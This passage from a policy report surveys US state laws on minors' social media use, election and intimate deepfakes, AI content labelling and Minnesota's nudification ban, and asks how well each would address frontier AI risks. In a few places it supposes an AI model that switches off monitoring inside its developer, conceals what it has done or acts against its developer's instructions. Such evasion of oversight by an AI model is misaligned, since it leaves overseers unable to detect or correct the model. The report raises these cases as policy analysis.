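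Twenty states had limited minors' access to social media by July 2026, according to Cortright (2026), in *Supreme Court Lets Texas Enforce Law Requiring App Stores To Verify Users’*. Courts disagree about these laws:

- In February 2026 a federal judge blocked Virginia's limits on minors' use, as Bissell, in *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*, describes.
- In June a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rule but kept a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)).
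- The same month the Sixth Circuit revived Ohio's parental consent rule for under-16s, according to Stan (2026), in *US court rules Ohio can restrict children’s use of social media*.
- In July the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law that makes app stores get parental consent before minors download apps (Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*).
- In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's SB 351, which requires age checks for all users and parental consent for those under 16.

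States were doing better in the appeals courts by late 2026, but the Georgia ruling is narrow. NetChoice lost because it had not shown everything the law covers, or even listed all of its own members that must comply, so a challenge with better evidence could still succeed.

### Design codes

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022, applies to any business whose online service children are likely to use, not just social media companies. The act defines "likely" using six indicators. Among other things, it requires businesses to estimate users' ages, restricts what they may do with children's data and bans "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. Violations cost up to $2,500 per affected child if negligent and $7,500 if intentional.

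The act also required businesses to assess and mitigate the risks that their data practices pose to children. This duty is the closest in social media law to the way AI developers assess risk, because the company must look for dangers before anyone complains. It has also fared worst in court. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept it blocked on First Amendment grounds, because it required businesses to judge and reduce children's exposure to harmful material.

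The case later came back to the same judges. Judge Smith's opinion in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) lifts the block on the act as a whole and on age estimation, because NetChoice had again failed to show everything the law covers. It keeps the limits on data use and dark patterns blocked, because they are too vague for businesses to know what they forbid. The risk assessment requirement was not part of this appeal and remains blocked.

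Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) calls the decision "a huge win" for children. NetChoice also claims victory, since five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the act may stay unenforceable for some time, and notes that other states' design codes use the same terms the court found vague.

### Addictive feeds and warning labels

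California's SB 976 bars platforms from using data about minors to select the posts in their feeds, unless a parent consents. The Ninth Circuit largely upheld the law in September 2025, according to *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson advises Common Sense Media. Such laws are hard to draft. R Street criticizes a 2022 Minnesota bill that would have banned using algorithms to target posts at minors but did not say which algorithms, even though showing the newest posts first also takes an algorithm.

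Minnesota had more success with warning labels, at least in the legislature. In 2025 it became the first state to require mental health warnings on social media, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). MPR News (2026) reports that California, New York and Colorado also passed label laws.

Warning-label laws are doing worse in court than age-check laws. A federal judge blocked Colorado's label law in November 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025), and Minnesota's was on hold on July 1, 2026, the day it was due to take effect (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, 2026). By late October, California faced a suit over its labels (Bilyk, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, 2026), and NetChoice sued New York on November 13 (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). The lenient *Zauderer* test would help the states only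 if the warnings are factual and uncontroversial, and R Street considers the evidence that social media harms minors mixed.

States borrowed much of their social media law from other fields. Minnesota defends its warning labels by comparing platforms to tobacco companies. States applied age checks to pornography sites before extending them to social media, and the design code's risk assessment takes its name, "Data Protection Impact Assessment", from European privacy law. An AI law that requires a warning or an impact assessment may therefore have copied tobacco or privacy law directly, so its similarity to social media law is weaker evidence of borrowing than it first appears.

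### Acting earlier and using the same tools

Legislators often say they have social media in mind when they regulate AI. Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said when opening a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023 that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real" (quoted in Carlton and Neikrie (2023), *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media*). In 2026, as the Illinois senate considered nearly 50 bills on AI and related subjects, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, said that government had got social media wrong and that "we cannot afford to get AI wrong" (Daily Herald's *‘We cannot afford to get AI wrong’*).

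Both senators say government should act earlier on AI than it did on social media. That lesson is about timing, so it is compatible with any kind of rule, including one designed from scratch for frontier models. The quotations show that social media influenced the senators' sense of urgency, but not that they copied social media laws.

Carlton and Neikrie go further and recommend using the same tools. They worked for two groups that campaign for social media reform, and they want AI law to build on California's design code, on proposed federal rules giving researchers access to platforms' data, and on duties of care towards minors. These tools could fit the risks of frontier AI poorly, though some transfer better than others. Letting outside researchers test a model, which they also propose, could reveal a dangerous capability, while a warning label could not. They also concede that AI will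 need new approaches to problems such as cybersecurity.

### The dispute over the comparison

In the University at Buffalo's *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes* (2025), law professor Mark Bartholomew argues for acting early. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 but did not testify before Congress until 2018. Bartholomew argues that by the time Congress seriously considered regulation, social media companies were rich enough to shape the debate. He blames the delay for worse teenage mental health, election interference and political polarization. He wants states to be free to experiment with AI rules.

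The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, doubts that regulating social media earlier would have helped. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* points out that Americans still disagree about whether platforms should remove more posts or fewer, so they were unlikely to have agreed 20 years ago, when they knew less. ITIF calls the comparison between social media and AI a "false equivalency" and wants government to identify specific harms from AI before regulating them.

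ITIF is right that nobody knows what early social media rules would have achieved. But Bartholomew's point about power does not depend on that, because companies may become harder to regulate as they grow, whether or not the first rules are good. Waiting to identify specific harms also works better for harms that are visible and start small, like many on social media, than for a biological attack.

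R Street argues that social media bills were often reactions to public anger and would not have achieved their aims. Senator Amy Klobuchar's Health Misinformation Act of 2021, for instance, would have let the federal health department define health misinformation. R Street observes that this would have given that power to the Trump administration, whose handling of COVID-19 Klobuchar had criticized. Some of R Street's predictions now look wrong. For example, it thought age checks were unlikely to survive in court, but several have since done so.

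The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) warns in *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* that regulating content would probably destroy any bipartisan agreement on AI. It notes that in 2015 about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. The parties then split over content moderation, with Democrats generally wanting more of it and Republicans less.

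The record in the states supports this for political speech but not for children's safety. Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states have passed laws on minors' use of social media, and California's design code passed without a vote against it. In the Illinois hearings, Republican Senator Sue Rezin called for "guardrails to protect minors". Protecting children can attract votes from both parties, while judging political content divides them, which helps to explain why child safety rules are the easiest parts of social media law to reuse for AI.

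### What the comparison leaves out

An analogy draws attention to what two things share and away from how they differ, so much can depend on which analogy is chosen. In the dispute over Minnesota's warning labels, the state's brief, *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), compares platforms to tobacco companies that hid what they knew about smoking, which would make a warning label an ordinary safety measure. NetChoice compares the label to a script that the government forces a speaker to read, which makes it look like censorship. Neither comparison is false, but each leaves out the feature that matters most to the other side.

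Comparing AI to social media draws attention to large companies rushing products to the public, children using those products, and false or harmful material spreading. Carlton and Neikrie list conspiracy theories, content inappropriate for children, election manipulation and fraud among the familiar problems. These are mostly cases of situation A, in which harmful output reaches a person. The comparison is much less useful for a model that privately helps an attacker, or one that acts against its developer's instructions before any release. Carlton and Neikrie also mention models that could design chemical weapons, but the history of social media offers no guidance on what to do about them.

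CSIS suggests aviation as another comparison. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators share anonymous incident reports through Mitre, a nonprofit research organization. Companies are more willing to report a problem if doing so won't damage their reputation or expose them to a lawsuit. Such reporting suits risks that only the company can see, which social media law mostly ignores. But a company can report only the incidents it notices, and an AI model may conceal what it has done.

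## Election deepfake laws and labels for synthetic media

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, now usually made with AI, of someone saying or doing something they never said or did. Election deepfakes often spread on social media, but states based most of their laws against them on election law. In 2024 California passed one that resembled social media regulation instead, and a federal judge struck it down within a year.

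### From two states to thirty-one

The table shows when each state passed its first election deepfake law, based on Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on June 15, 2026. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that supports these laws.

| Year | States passing their first law |
|---|---|
| 2019 | California, Texas |
| 2020–2022 | None |
| 2023 | Michigan, Minnesota, Washington |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin |
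| 2025 | Kentucky, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota |
| 2026 (to mid-June) | Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee, Vermont |

Thirty-three states have passed election deepfake laws. Massachusetts's law expired in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's, which leaves 31. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also gives a total of 31 for July 2026. According to Public Citizen, the laws had bipartisan support in every state that passed one. But Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in 2024, before the state got its law in 2026, and Virginia's governor vetoed two in 2025.

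The dates alone are poor evidence that states copied one another. No new state passed a law for three years, and then 16 did in 2024, the first presidential election year since cheap AI tools for faking voices and video became widely available. Before New Hampshire's primary, voters received robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice urging them not to vote. Each legislature could have reacted to the election, the new tools and the robocalls on its own.

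The details of the laws are better evidence. MultiState found that most states with a time limit chose the 90 days before an election, though nothing about deepfakes favours 90 days over 75 or 100. Some wording spread too. Texas's 2019 law bans deepfake videos made with intent to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". Minnesota's 2023 law, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), uses the same phrase.

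Texas added its deepfake ban to a section of the state election code that already contained that phrase and dealt with campaign messages that misstate their source. California's 2019 law also adapted an older rule, which allowed campaign photographs with a candidate's image pasted in only if they carried a notice that the picture was not accurate. The first two states were both extending rules on dishonest campaign material that had nothing to do with social media.

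### Disclosure and bans

Most states require a label. California's AB 2355, for example, makes political committees add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", as WashU Law's *Political Media* notes. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to identify the AI tool and give the date and time of creation. There was no equivalent federal rule as of June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a legal briefing for campaigns.

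MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as banning deceptive deepfakes even when they carry a disclaimer. Texas's ban covers only the last 30 days before an election.

People who track these laws disagree about which states ban election deepfakes and which require disclosure. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, a University of Denver report based on data to April 2026, classifies South Dakota's law as a ban and Oregon's as a disclosure law. MultiState leaves South Dakota off its list of outright bans and includes Oregon. Classification is difficult partly because some statutes forbid deceptive deepfakes but let a publisher escape liability by labelling them.

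Under either model, the duty usually falls on whoever makes or distributes the material. MultiState found that the laws typically exempt platforms, news organizations and recognizable satire. Most of their structure therefore comes from election law: a duty on the speaker, a period before the vote, and a disclaimer like the one telling voters who paid for an advertisement. Few states have adopted the main idea from social media law, that platforms should remove a fake when someone reports it. CAID describes new bills in New York, California and New Jersey that would make platforms liable for leaving up reported deepfakes. Vermont's bill with platform requirements, H 846, failed in May 2026.

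### Why narrow bills pass

CAID counts more than 400 state bills on deepfakes and other synthetic media since 2019, about 130 of them on elections. Among states whose sessions follow the calendar year, it found one bill in 2022, 59 in 2023, 42 in 2024 and 125 in 2025.

The report argues that deepfake bills pass when they define a harm narrowly and build on existing law, and stall when they need new regulatory systems. Election deepfakes have an obvious victim, the candidate, and legislators can add rules on them to campaign finance or election law. Legislators can address sexual deepfakes by extending harassment laws. Broader synthetic media bills, which cover fraud, defamation and commercial impersonation together, are more numerous but pass less often.

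CAID's enactment figures are too unreliable to test this. They add up to about 23 enacted laws on deepfakes of every kind, yet the same report says more than two dozen states have enacted election deepfake laws alone. It also says Indiana, Maine and Michigan have never introduced a deepfake bill, but Public Citizen lists enacted election deepfake laws in all three. Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* counts 174 deepfake laws since 2019. CAID's software finds bills by keyword and probably misses many, so its bill counts are best read as minimums.

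Other trackers also have gaps. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) reports 33 election bills in the 2025 sessions, none of them signed into law by June 27. But Public Citizen lists four states that had enacted such a bill by the end of May.

Ballotpedia's data support CAID's explanation, that narrow bills are more likely to pass, better than CAID's own data do. By July 10, 2025, states had adopted 64 deepfake laws that year, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). Most fell into two narrow categories, with 42 concerning sexual deepfakes and eight concerning political communications. Without reliable counts of failed bills, though, nobody can say how much narrowness improves a bill's chances. Legislators also have a personal reason to act on election deepfakes, since they are the people fake campaign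 videos are likely to depict.

If CAID is right, frontier risk is hard for state legislatures to legislate on, because a model that could help someone build a weapon has no identifiable victim yet, and legislators have no existing offense they can simply extend to its developer. A bill can also fail after the legislature passes it, as happened in California.

### California's two laws in court

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so. Governor Newsom denounced the video, and on September 17 he signed AB 2655 and AB 2839. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by his lawyers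 at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X Corp. and the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, later filed their own suits.

AB 2655 was the law that resembled social media regulation. It required large platforms to let Californians report deceptive election content. Platforms had to remove the most serious kinds within 72 hours of a report and label others. SB 981, which California enacted the same month, structured its removal duty for sexual deepfakes in the same way, and AB 2655 was open to the same challenge under Section 230.

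Judge John Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on August 5, 2025, relying only on that federal law and leaving the free speech arguments undecided, Courthouse News reported. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California made the ruling final in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). California appealed, and in January 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law (MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*). X and the other challengers filed their replies in March. In July, MultiState still described the law as blocked.

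AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election content. It covered realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in the result by misrepresenting election officials, ballots or voting machines. Anyone who received such a fake could sue the person who distributed it, even if that person had only reposted it. Parody was allowed only with a disclaimer, in type so large that it would have filled the screen in many of the videos made by the plaintiffs who challenged the law.

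Mendez struck this law down on August 29, in the same court's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The judge accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited evidence that they can mislead voters. The law failed because of how it pursued that interest:

- It penalized fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which made it discriminate by viewpoint.
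- Defamation law requires harm to a particular person, and fraud requires someone to rely on the lie. AB 2839 required neither, only that harm was reasonably likely.
- Its central test was too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and put off others, so its maker could not know whether it would harm the candidate. Asked in court whether the Harris video broke the law, California's own lawyer took no position.
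- California had not shown that milder measures would fail. It could have banned only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or let only the candidates who were harmed sue.

The main factual dispute was whether milder measures would work. California's expert testified that political deepfakes spread too fast for the government to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, X's system for letting users add corrections to posts. Mendez did not have to decide who was right, because under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that the alternatives are inadequate.

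California also defended the parody disclaimer by comparing it to campaign finance disclosures, which courts judge more leniently. Mendez rejected the comparison and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The ruling relied in part on the Ninth Circuit's decision against AB 587, the law on content moderation reports. States that model disclaimer rules on campaign finance law may not receive the same leniency from courts.

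The injunction protects only the people and companies that sued, so in principle California can still enforce AB 2839 against others. The suit did not challenge AB 2355, the labelling rule for political committees, which is the closest of the three to ordinary campaign finance law.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law is harsher in some ways. It makes it a crime to share a deepfake without the depicted person's consent and with intent to influence an election, if the person sharing it knows or should know that it is fake. In 2024 the legislature extended the period the law covers to include the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the time after absentee voting starts. A state or local candidate who breaks the law now forfeits the nomination or office.

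Kohls also sued in Minnesota, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to block the law, without deciding whether it violates the First Amendment. Kohls had no standing because the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, which excludes a video labelled as parody. Franson had standing, but she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for. Minnesota could therefore keep enforcing the ban during the lawsuit (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)).

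The decision also makes Minnesota's ban more like a disclosure law. The text of the law forbids deepfakes with or without a label, but under the court's reasoning a clear parody label can take a video outside the ban. The court did not say whether a plain "made with AI" label would do the same.

The dispute over counter-speech also arose in Minnesota, which filed statements from two experts arguing that free speech could not counteract deepfakes. One of them, Jeff Hancock, used ChatGPT while preparing his statement and cited an article that does not exist. The court threw out his statement, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

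X Corp. has challenged Minnesota's ban separately. In December 2025 a judge ruled that the company lacked standing for its claim under Section 230 (FindLaw). X amended its complaint, and Minnesota has asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). Kohls and Franson's case is on hold while the court considers coordinating the two cases. The ban has lasted longer than California's laws mainly for procedural reasons, so its survival is weak evidence that other states could safely copy it.

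### Labels built into AI systems

Unlike these laws, California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) binds the companies that produce generative AI systems, regardless of who uses them or why. It applies to systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than one million monthly visitors or users.

The duties cover images, video and audio, but not text. The company must embed hidden data in what its system generates, recording the company's name, the system and its version, and when the content was made. This data must be very difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The company must also let users add a visible label and offer a free tool for anyone to check whether its system made or altered a file. If it licenses the system to another business, the contract must require that business to keep the system embedding the hidden data. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty,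 and each day counts as a new violation.

In 2025 California amended the act with AB 853, which delayed its start from January to August 2, 2026, the date the European Union's transparency rules for AI-generated content were due to apply. AB 853 also extends the act to other companies. From 2027 large platforms must check posted files for data about their origin, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove that data. From 2028 makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer a way to mark genuine recordings.

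AB 853 gives platforms an easier task than AB 2655 did. They must pass on information about a file's origin, but they don't have to decide whether the file is deceptive or might sway an election. This should make the law easier to defend in court, although companies could still argue that it compels them to speak. According to CAID, such rules may be more durable than policing individual fakes.

A determined deceiver can avoid the law by using a small company's tool, running a freely downloadable model on their own computer, or re-recording a video from a screen. The law is more useful against careless fakes and for helping people prove that a real video is real.

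The threshold of one million users makes sense for labelling, because a popular system puts more synthetic media into circulation. But the number of users does not measure how dangerous a model is. The act applies to a simple image generator with two million visitors a month, but not to a far more capable model that only its developer's staff can use. It also does not require the developers it covers to test what their models can do or report how the models behave.

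### The 2026 elections

The November 2026 midterms were the first national elections in which most states had an election deepfake law. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* reports that campaigns and outside groups had by then begun using AI to imitate real people's voices and likenesses almost perfectly. By July, MultiState had seen several ads in the 2026 campaign with AI-generated or altered content.

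An AI-generated advertisement without a label did not necessarily break the law. Nineteen states had no law in force as of mid-June, and many of the others require a label only when a video is deceptive, so an AI-generated street scene needs none. Some laws also apply only shortly before an election. A 90-day window for the November 3 election opened on August 5, while Texas's 30-day ban began on October 4 and so would not have covered a fake speech posted in September. A good test of whether the laws work would compare disclosure rates for similar advertisements in states with and without a labelling rule, inside and outside the legal window.

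In situation A, these laws can reach someone who spreads a fake recording of a candidate, though often only shortly before an election. They don't address the danger in situation B, because expert help with an attack doesn't fake anyone's likeness, and SB 942 would at most require the developer to label any images, audio or video involved. In situation C, the model's output never leaves the company, so there is no deceptive publication to punish and there are no public users to count towards SB 942's threshold.

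## Laws against intimate deepfakes

An intimate deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. By July 2026, 48 states had laws on intimate deepfakes, according to *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026). The laws in 36 of those states cover both child sexual abuse material and images of adults made or shared without consent.

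These laws spread quickly. Ballotpedia counted 32 states with such laws in January 2025 and 45 by July 10. Public Citizen's tracker, last updated in October 2025, lists enacted laws in 46 states, all except Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico and Ohio. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* gives the same total for January 2026. Dawson and colleagues found 53 bills on intimate images in the 2025 sessions and none signed by June 27, but their data evidently missed many laws.

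### Extending older crimes

Most states already had laws punishing "revenge pornography", the sharing of real intimate images without the subject's consent, and have been amending them to cover fakes (MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, 2026). Arizona, for example, extended its offense to "realistic pictorial representations" (Orrick's *US AI Law Tracker*). California made a similar change with SB 926, while Louisiana wrote standalone laws (WashU Law's *Explicit Images*).

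Colorado's SB 25-288, which the governor signed in June 2025, broadened the state's two existing crimes of posting a private image, one for harassment and one for financial gain. Both now cover any "intimate digital depiction", a highly realistic but false image of someone's intimate body parts or of certain sexual acts. The act also gave victims a right to sue. The definition includes images made with ordinary editing software, so prosecutors do not have to prove that AI was involved. The table is based on Colorado General Assembly's *Intimate Digital Depictions Criminal & Civil Actions* (2025).

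| | Criminal offense | Civil claim |
|---|---|---|
| Act | An adult discloses the image, or threatens to, without consent and for harassment or financial gain | A person discloses the image, or threatens to, without consent |
| Victim | The person depicted; for the harassment offense, they must suffer physical, emotional or reputational harm | The person depicted, if identifiable and harmed |
| State of mind | A purpose of harassment or gain | Knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the victim did not consent, was identifiable and would suffer severe distress |
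| Consequence | A class 1 misdemeanor, or a class 6 felony if the discloser knew or should have known that it seriously and imminently threatened the safety of the victim or their family | The defendant's profits, plus actual damages or $150,000, exemplary damages and legal costs; a court can also order the defendant to stop |

Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a former colleague and emails it to her office. She can claim $150,000 without putting a dollar figure on her distress. If he only threatened to send the image, he could still be liable. These provisions would not apply if he made it and kept it to himself, because they require disclosure or a threat. Michigan's 2025 law goes further and makes it a crime to create AI-generated sexual images of someone without their written consent, according to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*.

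Colorado also expanded the crime of sexual exploitation of a child to include realistic computer-generated images of an identifiable child. Teenagers often make these fakes of one another, so the act has separate offenses for juveniles. Colorado Senate Democrats said that a teenager who posts an intimate image of someone of a similar age would face juvenile charges rather than adult charges of distributing child pornography.

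CAID says laws against intimate deepfakes usually specify a victim, a harmful act and a penalty, and cross-reference the criminal code. It also says these laws treat AI as an aggravating factor, but Colorado's does not, since it punishes real and fake images alike.

Some states may also have copied wording. Public Citizen wrote a model law for legislators, and 39 states introduced bills on the subject in a single session. None of the text-comparison studies looked for the model law's wording, so nobody knows how much of it ended up in statutes.

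### The duty to remove

Legislators turned to the removal duty in social media law because punishing the person who posted an image doesn't take the image down. California adapted its rule on reported child abuse images to sexual deepfakes in SB 981, and Florida and Utah also require platforms to remove intimate images on request, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)*.

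Few laws against intimate deepfakes impose requirements on platforms. Public Citizen's tracker lists more than 90 enacted measures and classifies only two, California's AB 621 and Florida's HB 1161, as platform requirements. This is an undercount, because the tracker classifies SB 981 by whom it protects rather than as a platform law. Even with a corrected count, criminal law would remain the main model for these laws, with one important addition from social media law.

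In May 2025 Congress made the removal duty national with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which also created criminal penalties. Platforms must remove an intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid notice, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*. Platforms have had to comply with the removal rule since May 19, 2026.

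The federal deadline is stricter than the one in California's SB 981, which normally gives a platform 30 days to decide but requires it to hide the image in the meantime. The federal act does not preempt state laws on these images, according to WashU Law, so a victim in California can use both. A state removal duty can conflict with Section 230, as California's did for election deepfakes, but Congress, unlike the states, can make exceptions to Section 230.

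### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims nationwide a right to sue, similar to the one in Colorado's law. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on January 13, 2026, amid an uproar over sexual images on Elon Musk's platform X (Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026)). It had stalled in the House by mid-November (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on* (2026)). CAID wrongly says the bill became law in 2024.

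Sources also disagree about where in the House the bill stalled. Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* places it in the Judiciary Committee since May 2025. That must be the House's own version, because the Senate had not yet passed its bill then. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* reports that the House is holding the Senate's bill "at the desk", meaning it has neither sent the bill to a committee nor voted on it. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page, warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before its December break.

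Victims could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of them without consent, requested and received one, or kept one intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue, and state laws that protect them at least as well would remain in force. The platforms where people share the images would not be liable.

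According to Semblen, labelling an intimate deepfake as fake would be no defense. Most election deepfake laws excuse labelled fakes because they address the harm of deception. But a sexual image can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake, so the transparency rules that states use for political advertisements would do little for victims.

### From the image to the tool

"Nudification" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. They let people with no editing skill produce such images in large numbers, so pursuing the individuals who post them is less effective. Colorado nevertheless exempted the technology's provider from its civil liability rules. Texas and California have passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services, and Minnesota went further in 2026.

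The immediate cause of Minnesota's law was Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, thousands of sexual images made with Grok were spreading on X. Minnesota said it passed the law to combat a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with products like Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). But some Minnesota legislators had wanted to regulate companies before then. In October 2025, Public Citizen listed a Minnesota bill, SF 1119, that included platform requirements.

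Minnesota's ban prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person, or doing it for them. Nudifying means generating an intimate part that the original image did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person pictured. The ban also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. Tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user are exempt, which probably protects ordinary photo editors.

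The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can also seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a tool that 100 people each used once could cost its owner $50 million.

The law can hold a company liable even if it did not know about the image or intend it. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, calls this strict liability and expects the court case to help settle what state of mind the Constitution requires before an AI company can be liable. The answer would affect any later law that holds developers liable for what their models produce, whatever the subject.

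### The lawsuit over Minnesota's ban

Minnesota legislators passed the state's nudify ban by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. The US Justice Department later filed in support of xAI (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban, reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The order is therefore weak evidence of whether the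 ban will survive.

The main weakness of Minnesota's law may be its breadth. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, points out that it takes its definition of "intimate parts", which includes the inner thigh, from the state's criminal sexual conduct code. That definition was written for sexual assault, where touching someone's inner thigh is serious, but a picture that shows one often isn't. The law also contains no exception for consent, so a shop's app that shows customers how they would look in running shorts could arguably break it, even though the customers asked for the picture.

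Such examples matter because xAI is challenging the whole law. In its brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argues that xAI has not come close to meeting the test *Moody v. NetChoice* set for such challenges. A narrower definition and a consent exception would make the law easier to defend and still cover the images that prompted it.

### Does the ban regulate model design?

Minnesota's law was a response to harmful images, but complying with it may require a company to change how its AI system works. The company could put filters around the model, for instance by refusing to edit photographs of real people or by checking each image before the user sees it. It could also change the model itself, by training it to refuse such requests or keeping nude images out of its training data. The law doesn't specify a method. Filters might be enough for a service that runs on the company's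 own computers, so in that case the law regulates the service more than the model.

Filters work less well on a model that people can download, because users can remove them. The developer would have to build the protection into the model itself, and users might still undo it by retraining the model. It is unclear how far the law applies to such models. A court would have to decide whether the developer still "owns or controls" software on someone else's computer, and whether running it takes enough technical skill to fall under the exemption.

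xAI says Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against making these images, and it has sued users whom it accuses of evading them. Under the Minnesota law, good safeguards are not a defense if an image still gets through. This gives companies a strong reason to keep improving them, but could also lead them to block harmless edits.

The approach has advantages. The victims are identifiable and have a reason to complain, and a court can look at the picture. A company can test its tool on a volunteer's photograph before release, and investigators can run the same test. California's blocked ban on deceptive election content used a much vaguer standard, which was whether a fake was likely to harm a candidate's chances.

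But the approach deals with one known misuse at a time. Minnesota acted after people had used these tools to abuse others. A company could block every nude image without knowing whether its model can help someone break into a hospital's network, and the law does not require it to find out or to tell the state. A similar ban for biological weapons would also be much harder to write. Nearly all unwanted nude images are recognizable as such, but the same advice on growing a bacterial culture could help a student or an attacker.

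In situation A, these laws give someone depicted in a sexual deepfake a claim against the person who shared it and a way to get it removed. If Minnesota's ban survives, they also give that person a claim against the company whose tool made it. The laws don't apply to the expert help with an attack in situation B, or to the model switching off monitoring inside the company in situation C, because neither involves an image of a person.

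## Companion chatbot laws

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI market chatbots for this purpose, and many people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT the same way. Companion chatbot laws are the state AI laws closest to social media regulation. Stephen Padilla, the Democratic state senator who wrote California's two main chatbot laws, said the second would "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster", according to his office.

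### The first two laws

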